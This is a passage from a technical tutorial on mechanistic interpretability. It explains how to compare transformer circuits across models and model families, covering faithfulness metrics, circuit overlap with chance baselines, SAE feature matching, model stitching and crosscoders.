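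The same study shows how misleading equal size can be, even when the model and task stay the same. The task was to copy a word from a repeated sequence. The study compared ACDC with EAP-IG circuits of the same size, then enlarged the EAP-IG circuits until they reached at least half of the full model's accuracy:

| Model | ACDC accuracy | EAP-IG accuracy at the same size | Size EAP-IG needed |
|---|---|---|---|
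| Pythia-160M | 92% | 15% | 2 times ACDC's |
| Pythia-410M | 96% | 9% | 3 times |
| Pythia 1B | 93% | 6% | 3 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 88% | 2% | 5 times |

At equal size, the EAP-IG circuits seem to have missed the mechanism, though with more edges they do much of the task. This may be because EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its top edges may not form complete paths. EAP-IG scores well on MIB, but those scores are weak evidence of how well it finds circuits this small.

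A fairer rule is to keep the smallest circuit that reaches a set level of performance in each model. Tigges and colleagues set this level at 80% of the full model's performance. They ranked edges by absolute score and used binary search to find how many to keep, from one edge up to 5% of the model's edges. The search therefore determines circuit size, which tended to be larger in larger Pythia models.

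Binary search assumes performance rises steadily with size, but adding an edge that opposes the right answer can lower it, so a few smaller sizes are worth checking too. A minimum of 80% also accepts a circuit at 300%, which an upper limit such as 120% would exclude. If no circuit below the size limit qualifies, that should go in the results.

The meaning of "80%" also depends on the formula. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, and the counterfactual reverses it to −4.0. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.4 keeps 2.4 / 4.0 = 60% by simple division, but MIB's formula gives (2.4 + 4.0) / 8.0 = 80%. If the counterfactual used three different names, the empty circuit's logit difference would be about zero, and both formulas would give about 60%. The source and target therefore need both the same formula and the same threshold.

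### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Suppose a search keeps only one edge from head 4.11, the one to induction head 5.5. Edge-level evaluation passes the original output of 4.11 to 5.5 and the counterfactual output to every other component. Source-level evaluation passes the original output to all later components, because 4.11 is the source of at least one selected edge. The circuit then benefits from connections that the search rejected.

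*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the difference on the edges shared by the circuits for all five of its input conditions. Source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of this shared core by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. The core was an incomplete circuit, so extra connections could raise its accuracy a lot. The full circuits already recovered most of the models' accuracy at edge level, so the inflation for them would have to be smaller.

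The gap grew with model size, so source-level scores could make a large target look like a better match than a small one. Edge-level evaluation is the right test for a claim about particular connections. If the claim is about which heads take part, ablating whole heads is enough, as long as the researcher does the same in both models.

### How much a faithfulness score can move

In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* showed how much scores depend on these choices. It surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of six settings: the size of the units, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction (noising or denoising), and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

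The IOI circuit's score of 87% came from mean-ablating whole heads at specific positions. Other combinations of ablation settings gave the same circuit scores above 100% or below 0%. Edge ablation gave higher scores than node ablation, and its median score at specific positions was well over 100%. So edge ablation is not always the stricter test, perhaps because it also blocks connections that work against the right answer.

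Faithfulness rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activations. It was also much higher when the study averaged the percentages for each prompt than when it divided one average by another. Some prompts had faithfulness percentages in the tens of thousands, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A comparison between families should therefore divide the averages and report the spread across prompts separately.

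Later work has dealt with part of the problem. MIB holds the settings fixed and tests many circuit sizes, which makes methods comparable, but the scores still depend on those settings. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added a removal test that subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the target task. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest by signed score was among the most damaging interventions on four of five tasks. For three of the five, however, it damaged the other tasks more than the target task, because many of the same heads ranked highly for several tasks.

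## Comparing the circuits found in two models

Once a researcher has a circuit for the same task in both models, the obvious next step is to measure how much the two circuits overlap. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two circuits is the number of heads or edges they share divided by the number of different heads or edges in the two circuits combined. If circuits of 10 and 12 edges share 6, they have 16 different edges between them, and the overlap is 6 / 16 = 0.375.

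Measuring the overlap between two circuits by head number only makes sense if the same number refers to the same head in both models, which isn't true across model families. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 small doesn't correspond to head 9.9 in Pythia-160M, but the code will run without an error because both models have 12 layers of 12 heads. Two random sets of 26 heads out of 144 have an average intersection over union of about 0.10, so comparing head numbers would produce a plausible-looking figure even if the models had nothing in common.

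A researcher can describe each head by its role, then compare the roles and their connections between the two models. More coarsely, they can compare the circuits' size, depth and mix of components, or which tasks share parts within each model.

### A worked role graph

A role graph has one node for each head role and one for the output. An edge means that heads with one role affect heads with another, as measured by path patching. Each edge can have a weight, such as the sender's share of the total absolute effect on the receiver, which Tigges and colleagues calculated for Pythia. In the table, the source model's edges are those that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small, but the weights and the target model are invented.

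| Connection | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token → induction | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Duplicate-token → S-inhibition | 0.30 | 0 |
| Induction → S-inhibition | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| S-inhibition → name mover | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Name mover → output | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Negative name mover → output | 0.20 | 0 |
| S-inhibition → output | 0 | 0.10 |

The models share four of the seven connections, so the overlap is 4 / 7 = 0.57. A weighted version divides the sum of the smaller weights in each row by the sum of the larger weights. This gives a higher overlap, 2.1 / 3.2 = 0.66, because the connections that differ are mostly weak.

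Some overlap would occur by chance. There are 19 possible connections if information can skip steps but only flow forward, from previous-token and duplicate-token heads to induction heads, then to S-inhibition heads, then to both kinds of name mover, and finally to the output. Random graphs with five of these connections would overlap with the source's six by 0.18 on average, and only about 2% would reach 0.57.

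The weights also show that heads with no known role, which the role graph leaves out, account for 40% of the effect on the target's S-inhibition heads, compared with 30% in the source. A researcher should report these shares, because a graph built only from the source's roles cannot show a role that exists only in the target.

Even a perfect match between the two circuits would leave some doubt about what the heads compute. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by Franco and colleagues in which the same IOI head kept its role but carried different internal signals on different prompt templates.

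### How much circuits vary within one model

To interpret an overlap of 0.57 between two models, a researcher needs to know how much two circuits from the same model overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured this on its word-copying task. For each of five Pythia models, the study ran ACDC three times in each of five conditions, with new prompts for every run, which gave 75 circuits. Four conditions used words from different frequency bands in the training data, and the fifth mixed them.

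The last column of the table shows the expected overlap between random circuits of the same size. If each circuit keeps a fraction p of the edges, this overlap is about p / (2 − p).

| Model | Same band, different runs | Different bands | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
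| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

In Pythia-1.4B, repeating the search on the same kind of prompt found circuits with an overlap of only 0.385. Changing the word-frequency band lowered the overlap by another 0.019. Most of the difference between the circuits would therefore have appeared without changing the band, so someone who saw only the figure for different bands could wrongly conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

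The circuits also performed the same task despite their different edges. On prompts from another run in the same band, a circuit's average accuracy was 99% to 102% of its accuracy on its own prompts. Edges that appeared in only one condition raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% of the gain in their own condition.

In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that met this requirement kept only 14% of the accuracy, probably because the search had picked different but interchangeable routes each time.

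Whole circuits did not always transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. The study's explanation is that the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the circuits again differed in structure and transferred broadly, but the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

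To check that the tests behind these results could detect a real difference, the study trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt signalled whether to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules, and in six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that recalling memorised answers depended on MLP blocks.

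In those six models, circuits from repeated runs on the same rule overlapped by 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their size, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they differ this clearly, but might miss a subtler difference in a large pretrained model.

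No fixed cut-off would work for both experiments. An overlap of 0.4 is normal for repeated runs in Pythia-1.4B but would be surprisingly low in the small transformers. One solution is to place the observed overlap on a scale from chance to the level of repeated runs:

adjusted overlap = (observed − chance) / (repeated runs − chance)

If role graphs from repeated runs in the same model overlapped by 0.80, the worked example would score (0.57 − 0.18) / (0.80 − 0.18) = 0.63. If this overlap differs between the two models, the researcher should report both values, because the noisier model limits how closely the circuits can agree.

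Role graphs may be less noisy than lists of edges. In Pythia-1B, every head the study labelled an induction head belonged to the core shared by all conditions, as did seven of the eight in Pythia-410M. The edges unique to one condition came disproportionately from heads that attend to the first token or spread their attention widely. Building a role graph from each run would show directly whether the roles are more stable than the edges.

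The study recommends at least three runs, keeping only the edges that appear in most of them, and at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more.

A researcher cannot test a circuit from Pythia by running its edges inside Llama, but can compare how circuits transfer within each model. For IOI, the researcher could find two circuits in each model, one for prompts that put the indirect object first and one for prompts that put the subject first, then test each circuit on the other set of prompts. If the circuits transfer in Pythia but not in Llama, the models probably differ in how they handle name order.

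### The same task can overlap less than different tasks

Changing the discovery method can alter a circuit more than changing the task. Li and Subramani studied circuits made up of attention heads and whole MLP blocks in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

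The most extreme case was Gemma 2, where EAP-IG returned identical circuits for IOI and for Boolean logic, a task with prompts such as "true and (false or true) =". According to the published sizes and percentages, this circuit had about 21 MLP blocks and one attention head. MLP blocks cannot move information between positions, so it is unlikely to explain how Gemma finds the right name. The circuit may consist mostly of parts that Gemma needs for any task.

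Some of the high overlap would also occur by chance. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and two random sets of 21 would overlap by about 0.68. A chance baseline should therefore match the circuits' numbers of heads and MLP blocks separately.

Overlap alone does not show whether two circuits share a mechanism. Pythia's copying circuits overlapped little but were interchangeable, while Gemma's circuits for unrelated tasks were identical. It is more informative to compare the effects of ablation and the circuits' specificity, which is how much more each circuit matters for its own task than for others.

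Li and Subramani tested specificity by splitting each pair of circuits into the parts they shared and the parts unique to one task. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. For addition, removing the unique parts reduced accuracy by 95% on that task and by 25% on the others. The parts unique to IOI were not very important even for IOI.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Of the three shared heads, head 4.10 attended mainly to the first token. Head 15.18 attended to the tokens that mattered for each task, with 47% of its attention on the names in IOI and 34% on the digits in addition. This head could appear in a name-mover search and pass an ablation test without being specific to names.

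Circuits made of smaller units were more specific to their tasks. With single MLP neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except those for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. IOI was again an exception, because removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. That circuit contained only neurons that recurred on at least half of the prompts, and these may represent the sentence template rather than the names.

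These results suggest adding a control in which the researcher also compares the source model's IOI circuit with the target model's circuit for an unrelated task. If the role graphs match as well as they do when both circuits are for IOI, the similarity comes from general-purpose components and is not evidence of a shared IOI circuit.

### Size, depth and component mix

A researcher who cannot identify the roles can still compare the overall shape of two circuits, though even this is easy to get wrong. The table uses Li and Subramani's average circuits for single IOI prompts. These circuits contain the 10% of each model's components that EAP-IG ranked highest.

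| Model | Heads included | MLP blocks included | MLP share of the circuit | Share of the model's MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 of 208 | 22.2 of 26 | 93% | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.2 of 672 | 21.8 of 28 | 31% | 78% |
| Qwen3-4B | 88.7 of 1,152 | 30.3 of 36 | 25% | 84% |

The IOI circuits in Gemma, Llama and Qwen each include around four-fifths of the model's MLP blocks. These blocks make up most of Gemma's circuit, while attention heads make up most of the other two, because each circuit is limited to 10% of its model's components. Gemma has so few components that the MLP blocks nearly fill its circuit, leaving room for about two heads. Llama and Qwen have many more heads, so their circuits have room for dozens. The difference in MLP share is therefore not good evidence that Gemma relies more on MLP blocks to solve IOI.

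The same problem affects comparisons of relative depth. Gemma's circuits are spread more evenly across the layers than those of Llama and Qwen, but every layer has one MLP block, so any circuit that includes nearly all the MLP blocks will be spread evenly. Comparing the depths of heads and MLP blocks separately would avoid this, as would stopping each search at equal faithfulness instead of a fixed percentage. Depth also depends on the discovery method, since EAP-IG circuits are earlier in the model than those from relevance patching.

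In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) compared two code models from different families, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, without matching any of their parts. The study covered 58 Python constructs, such as loops and imports, and 57 Rust constructs. For each construct, Wilam collected the MLP outputs that stayed active across many prompts, then calculated what fraction of them were inactive when its keyword appeared only as ordinary text, such as in a comment.

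The constructs ranked similarly by this fraction in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The fraction peaked much earlier in DeepSeek, around layers 6 to 7 of 32, than in Qwen, around layers 17 to 19 of 28. Wilam concludes that the task determines which constructs get dedicated circuitry, while the model determines which layers contain it.

The two models' rankings agree fairly strongly, but this may be partly because both were tested on the same prompts. A keyword that also has everyday uses is harder to separate from ordinary text in any model. Despite the correlation, keywords such as "import" and "break" had a much higher average fraction than constructs such as loops in Qwen (0.31 against 0.09), while the two groups were almost equal in DeepSeek.

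The depth result is less secure. Wilam used the same threshold for both models, counting an output as active if its absolute value exceeded 0.5. This could favour different layers in each model if their activations differ in scale. For the six Python keywords that Wilam examined closely, DeepSeek had almost no active outputs before layers 10 to 12, so a peak at layers 6 to 7 for these keywords would be based on very few active outputs. The "circuits" are also sets of outputs selected because they were active, rather than for their causal effect, so the comparison is better evidence about the models' representations than about how they carry out a task.

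### Comparing how tasks group together

Another approach compares tasks within each model first. If two tasks share components in GPT-2 small, a researcher can check whether they also share components in Llama. This doesn't require matching any heads between the models.

Zhang and colleagues grouped twelve tasks in GPT-2 small in this way. Two tasks count as similar if the gradient directions that their method finds for each one point the same way. To judge whether the similarity within a head or MLP matrix exceeded chance, they compared it with that of random sets of directions of the same size. The tasks formed four families and two loners:

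- **Comparing numbers:** two versions of the greater-than task
- **Subject–verb agreement:** three versions
- **Recalling facts:** a country's capital and a person's country
- **Gender and pronouns:** three tasks
- **On their own:** IOI and naming an object's colour

To compare this with the grouping in another model, the researcher can count pairs of tasks. Twelve tasks make 66 pairs, and the GPT-2 small grouping puts 8 of them in the same family. Suppose another model moves one pronoun task into the fact-recall family. It also has 8 pairs in the same family, and 6 of these match. The two groupings treat 62 of the 66 pairs alike, or 94%, but most of this agreement comes from pairs that both models keep apart. By chance, about 8 × 8 / 66 = 0.97 of the same-family pairs would match, so a fairer score is:

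(6 − 0.97) / (8 − 0.97) = 0.72

This formula is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

Li and Subramani's results already provide some cross-family evidence of this kind. In all five of their models, the circuits for the easy and hard versions of the science quiz were very similar, with an overlap of 0.76 to 0.96 when the units were heads and MLP blocks. But the two versions have the same format and come from the same benchmark, so any model would probably group them together. A grouping is better evidence of shared mechanisms if it puts together tasks with different wording. To check this, the researcher can also group the tasks by the words in their prompts and see whether the models agree on any similarities that the wording doesn't explain.

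The measure of similarity can also change how tasks are grouped. Merullo and colleagues found that IOI and the colour task share about 78% of their heads in GPT-2 medium, yet Zhang and colleagues' method groups neither task with any other in GPT-2 small. The two studies used different measures as well as different models, and two tasks can use the same head while depending on different directions within it. A researcher comparing two models therefore needs to apply the same measure to both.

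Components that seem specific to one task can also affect others. Zhang and colleagues tested two components that seemed specific to subject–verb agreement by keeping only their directions in the residual stream. This raised the logit difference by 0.53 to 0.80 on the agreement tasks, but by 2.20 on a gender-bias task. Effects on the gender-bias task tended to be larger overall, but the components clearly do more than handle agreement.

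### "Transfer coefficients" between families

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports a single similarity score for circuits in different model families. Each model's circuit consists of features from that model's own dictionary. The score, called the "transfer coefficient", is the Jaccard overlap between the two circuits' edges after their features have been matched.

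| Models compared | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | Pronoun resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The cross-family scores range from 0.38 to 0.73, compared with an overlap of 0.385 between repeated runs in Pythia-1.4B. This comparison is hard to interpret because the paper says only that it matched features by the correlation of their activations. It does not specify which texts it used, how it aligned tokens between different tokenizers, the minimum correlation for a match, or whether several features could match the same one.

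The circuit sizes suggest that the matching was not one-to-one. For modular arithmetic, the Llama-7B circuit has 3,412 edges and the Llama-70B circuit has 8,923. With one-to-one matching, their overlap could be at most 3,412 / 8,923 = 0.38, but the reported score is 0.82. The largest GPT-2 circuit that the paper's method found for this task has 623 edges, which would limit its overlap with Llama-7B to 0.18, but the reported score is 0.68. Uddin and colleagues may have let several edges match one, or compared circuits other than those they list, and either would change what the score means.

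The comparison also lacks a chance baseline. The dictionaries range from 6,144 features in GPT-2 small to 65,536 in Llama-70B, and with so many candidates, some will correlate by accident. Among 65,536 unrelated features with normally distributed activations, the best match over 100 text samples would have a correlation of about 0.4. Shuffling the feature matches and recalculating the overlap could have provided an estimate of the chance level, as could comparing arithmetic in one model with pronoun resolution in the other.

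The circuits also leave out attention heads, which Uddin and colleagues acknowledge is a serious gap for pronoun resolution, and it would be for IOI too. The paper reports the proportion of each model's accuracy that its circuit preserves, but not the accuracy itself. Without that figure, it is unclear whether GPT-2 small can do modular arithmetic at all, since it got none of Huang's ordinary addition problems right. The paper counts a circuit as sufficient only if it preserves more than 90% of the model's accuracy, and the two Llama circuits for modular arithmetic preserve 87% and 82%.

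In the table, the pair of Llama models has the highest score on every task, which is at most weak evidence that circuits are more alike within a family than across families. The scores don't measure the percentage of a circuit that carries over to another family.

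## Translating features between models

In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads write two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. To test whether another model carries the same signals, a researcher has to find the corresponding directions in that model's activations. GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, have no coordinates in common. GPT-2 small represents each token with a list of 768 numbers, and Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096. Even in two models of equal width, the same slot in the list would represent different things.

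A researcher can match features from two separately trained dictionaries, fit a linear map between the two models' activation spaces, or train one dictionary on activations from both models. Each method produces candidate features that still need causal tests in the target model.

### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units for comparing models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead describes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. For an activation h, it computes:

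z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here z contains one number per feature, and σ is a function that sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α · (sparsity penalty)

The penalty discourages the SAE from using many features at once. TopK SAEs limit how many are used directly, by keeping only the k largest values in z. At the second "John" in the running example, an SAE might use one feature for the name, another for a repeated word and a few dozen more for grammar and context.

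Researchers can compare two features by the text that activates them or by their directions. Directions can be compared directly only when both dictionaries describe the same model, so a comparison between models has to start with the text.

### Matching features by when they fire

The researcher runs the same text through both models and records every feature's activation on every token. The researcher then pairs each feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own. Correlation ignores scale, so a feature with activations of 0, 2, 0 and 3 on four tokens correlates perfectly with one at 0, 20, 0 and 30.

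*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) uses this method to compare Pythia-160M with a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. (The lead author is not the Wang of the IOI study.) Mamba passes information between tokens through a running state instead of attention heads. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer of both models, then ran a million tokens of web text through them. They also compared two Pythia models trained from different seeds, and two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

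| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

The first two rows show that most of the shortfall from 1 in Mamba's score of 0.74 appears even when the model is the same. Switching from another Pythia to Mamba lowers the score by only another 0.02. The search in Mamba had an advantage, though, because Mamba's 24 layers gave it twice as many candidates as Pythia's 12. Pythia and this Mamba also share a tokenizer and training data, so the result covers architecture but not the other differences between model families.

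A high correlation can also mean very little. The pairs with correlations close to 1 were mostly simple features that fire on a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. Both models read the same text, so two features that fire on every comma will match regardless of how the models use commas. More complex features usually had correlations of 0.3 to 0.8, and those below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable. For IOI, matching a feature for the name "John" would therefore be easy but uninformative. Matching one for "a name that has appeared before" would be more useful, but the correlation would probably be lower even if both models had the feature.

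Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether matched features are also arranged in the same way. If the feature for "king" is close to the one for "queen" in one model, is it in the other? After pairing features by correlation, they compared the directions using two measures that don't depend on the models' coordinates:

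- **SVCCA** looks for combinations of coordinates in the two models that rise and fall together across the feature pairs, then averages their correlations.
- **RSA** lists the distance between every two features in each model and correlates the two lists.

For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the same features were paired at random. RSA was only 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. A linear transformation can therefore align the features fairly well, but the distances between individual features agree much less.

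These scores cover only a minority of features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or spaces, pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The text sample was also small, at 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. If two unrelated features each fire only once in such a sample, on the same token, their correlation is 1. Requiring a minimum number of activations would prevent this.

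Features that matched well on activations were not always arranged similarly. In some cases, feature pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 had an SVCCA score of only 0.03. Results also varied by topic. Features for countries were arranged similarly in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M (0.72, against 0.14 for random pairs). In Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the score for countries was 0.39, not significantly above chance (p = 0.07).

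Each of these models was paired with one that uses the same tokenizer, because the method requires an activation from both models for the same token. Llama and Qwen use different tokenizers, so matching features between them requires aligning the text first.

### Two dictionaries for one model already disagree

An SAE starts from random weights, and the features it finds depend partly on that start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

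By this test, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still interpretable. If a source feature has no match in the target, the target's SAE may not have learned it.

The figure depends on the set-up. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and found that a feature had a 75% chance on average of reappearing in another run. Their test was easier to pass because it compared only decoder directions. Their dictionaries also had 16,384 features, half as many as the Pythia ones, and Paulo and Belrose had found that features reappear more often in smaller dictionaries. They also found that features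 reappear more often in older SAEs with an explicit sparsity penalty than in TopK SAEs.

Most of the GPT-2 features reappeared either in nearly every run (stable features) or in almost none (unstable features). Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their firing less often. Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

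The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so they were not just noise. Many different pairs of arrows can describe the same plane, and SAEs seem to describe this region with different features each time. The target's dictionary could likewise divide the information in the IOI name signal among different features. If no single feature matches, the researcher can take the closest few and patch the part of the activation that lies in the space they span.

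*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a dictionary can function well without having reproducible features, so its quality scores won't reveal the problem. The researcher should train at least two dictionaries per model and use the agreement between them as the ceiling for any comparison across models. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and kept those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the resulting dictionary explained nearly as much of the activations as an ordinary one.

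Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Agreement between Gemma Scope SAEs for neighbouring layers may therefore be partly an artefact of the shared seed.

### Carrying a direction across a linear map

A linear map avoids the need for a second dictionary. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted one map from a small model to a larger one and another map back:

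up(h_A) = h_A · P↑ + b↑

down(h_B) = h_B · P↓ + b↓

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations on the same token, P↑ and P↓ are matrices, and b↑ and b↓ are fixed offsets. Chen and colleagues trained both maps together on this loss, where MSE is the mean squared error:

loss = MSE(up(h_A), h_B) + MSE(down(h_B), h_A) + α · MSE(down(up(h_A)), h_A) + α · MSE(up(down(h_B)), h_B)

The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activations. The last two penalise information lost on a round trip.

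They tested the maps by running one model's early layers, translating the activations, and running the other model's later layers on the result. The table shows the prediction error on web text (lower is better).

| Models | Small model | Large model | Starts small, ends large | Starts large, ends small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
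| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these results as close to the original models' performance. That is fair for GPT-2, where the stitched model that ends in GPT-2 medium does about as well as GPT-2 small, but generous for the other two pairs. Stitching from Gemma 2 2B into 9B raises the error by 0.92, or 39%. The error is a logarithm, so the typical probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 2.5. The stitched Gemma and Pythia models also do worse than either of their original models alone, so the smaller model's limits can't fully explain the higher error.

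A feature's direction v crosses with the matrix alone:

v_B = v_A · P↑

The offset drops out because a direction is a difference between two activations, and both activations would receive the same offset.

The same approach can transfer a whole SAE. One map converts the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, the smaller model's SAE reconstructs it, and the other map converts the result back. For Gemma 2 9B, an SAE transferred from Gemma 2 2B left 21% to 42% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Part of the reason is that Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and the 9B model has 3,584, so the transferred features can span at most 64% of the larger model's dimensions. A transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, starting from one reduced the compute needed to reach a high level of accuracy by 30% to 50%.

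Other transferred directions had mixed success. Probes are simple classifiers that read a property, such as a text's topic, from an activation. Probes trained on Pythia-70M worked about as well on translated activations from Pythia-160M as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. Chen and colleagues also transferred steering vectors, which are directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Vectors that make Gemma answer in another language transferred well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

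Features for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, generally transferred well between GPT-2 models. Features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. If this pattern holds for IOI, the position signal might be easier to transfer than the name signal, but the study didn't test either one.

A poor transfer is hard to interpret because the map is trained to reproduce the whole activation on ordinary text. A direction that varies little on that text contributes little to the loss, so the map may reproduce it poorly even if IOI depends on it. The researcher can include IOI-style prompts in the map's training text, using different names from those in the test. The study also tested only pairs of models from a single family that shared a tokenizer.

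### Crosscoders and why they favour shared features

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once, so that both use one list of features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply it to models with different architectures. Leaving out the bias terms, it computes:

f = BatchTopK((x_A · E_A + x_B · E_B) / 2)

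x̂_A = f · D_A

x̂_B = f · D_B

Each model has its own encoder matrix E and decoder matrix D, but both share the feature activations f. BatchTopK keeps only the largest activations in a batch, an average of k per token. The direction of feature i is row i of D_A in model A and row i of D_B in model B. Training therefore produces matched pairs of features without a separate matching step.

The usual way to tell whether a feature belongs to one model is its relative decoder norm:

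R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

If the feature's direction has length 3 in model A and 1 in model B, R is 0.75. A value near 0.5 suggests a shared feature, and a value near 1 suggests one that only model A has.

Training pushes features towards an R of 0.5. Suppose two concepts are equally strong, and representing either one reduces the squared error by 1 in each model that has it. A concept in both models reduces the total loss by 2, while a concept in only one reduces it by 1, but each takes up one active feature. The crosscoder therefore learns the shared concept first. Jiralerspong and Bricken confirmed this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which were in only one model. Every crosscoder design they tried learned those 102 later than the rest. In a standard crosscoder for Llama and Qwen, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average R of only 0.89.

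This bias makes a researcher testing whether a circuit transfers more likely to conclude that the models share a feature. The calculation of f adds to the bias because it averages the models' contributions. If Llama contributes 6 to a feature and Qwen contributes 0, the average is 3 and the feature can fire for both. A shared feature's activations correlate perfectly across the models by construction. To check that both models represent the concept, the researcher should compare the contributions from x_A · E_A and x_B · E_B.

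Two variants reduce the bias. In a designated shared feature crosscoder, 10% of the features have the same direction in both models and can fire more often. They absorb much of what the models have in common and leave more room for differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken's own design, the dedicated feature crosscoder, divides the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Model A's activation is rebuilt from its own features and the shared ones, and model B's in the same way:

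loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + α · (auxiliary loss)

The auxiliary loss revives features that have stopped firing. A feature reserved for Llama has a length of exactly zero in Qwen, so nothing in training pushes it to become shared. On the artificial data, this design recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also wrongly labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

### Aligning text across tokenizers

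A crosscoder needs pairs of activations that correspond to the same text, even when the two tokenizers split it differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm moves through both token sequences together:

1. Skip tokens without content, such as whitespace and start tokens.
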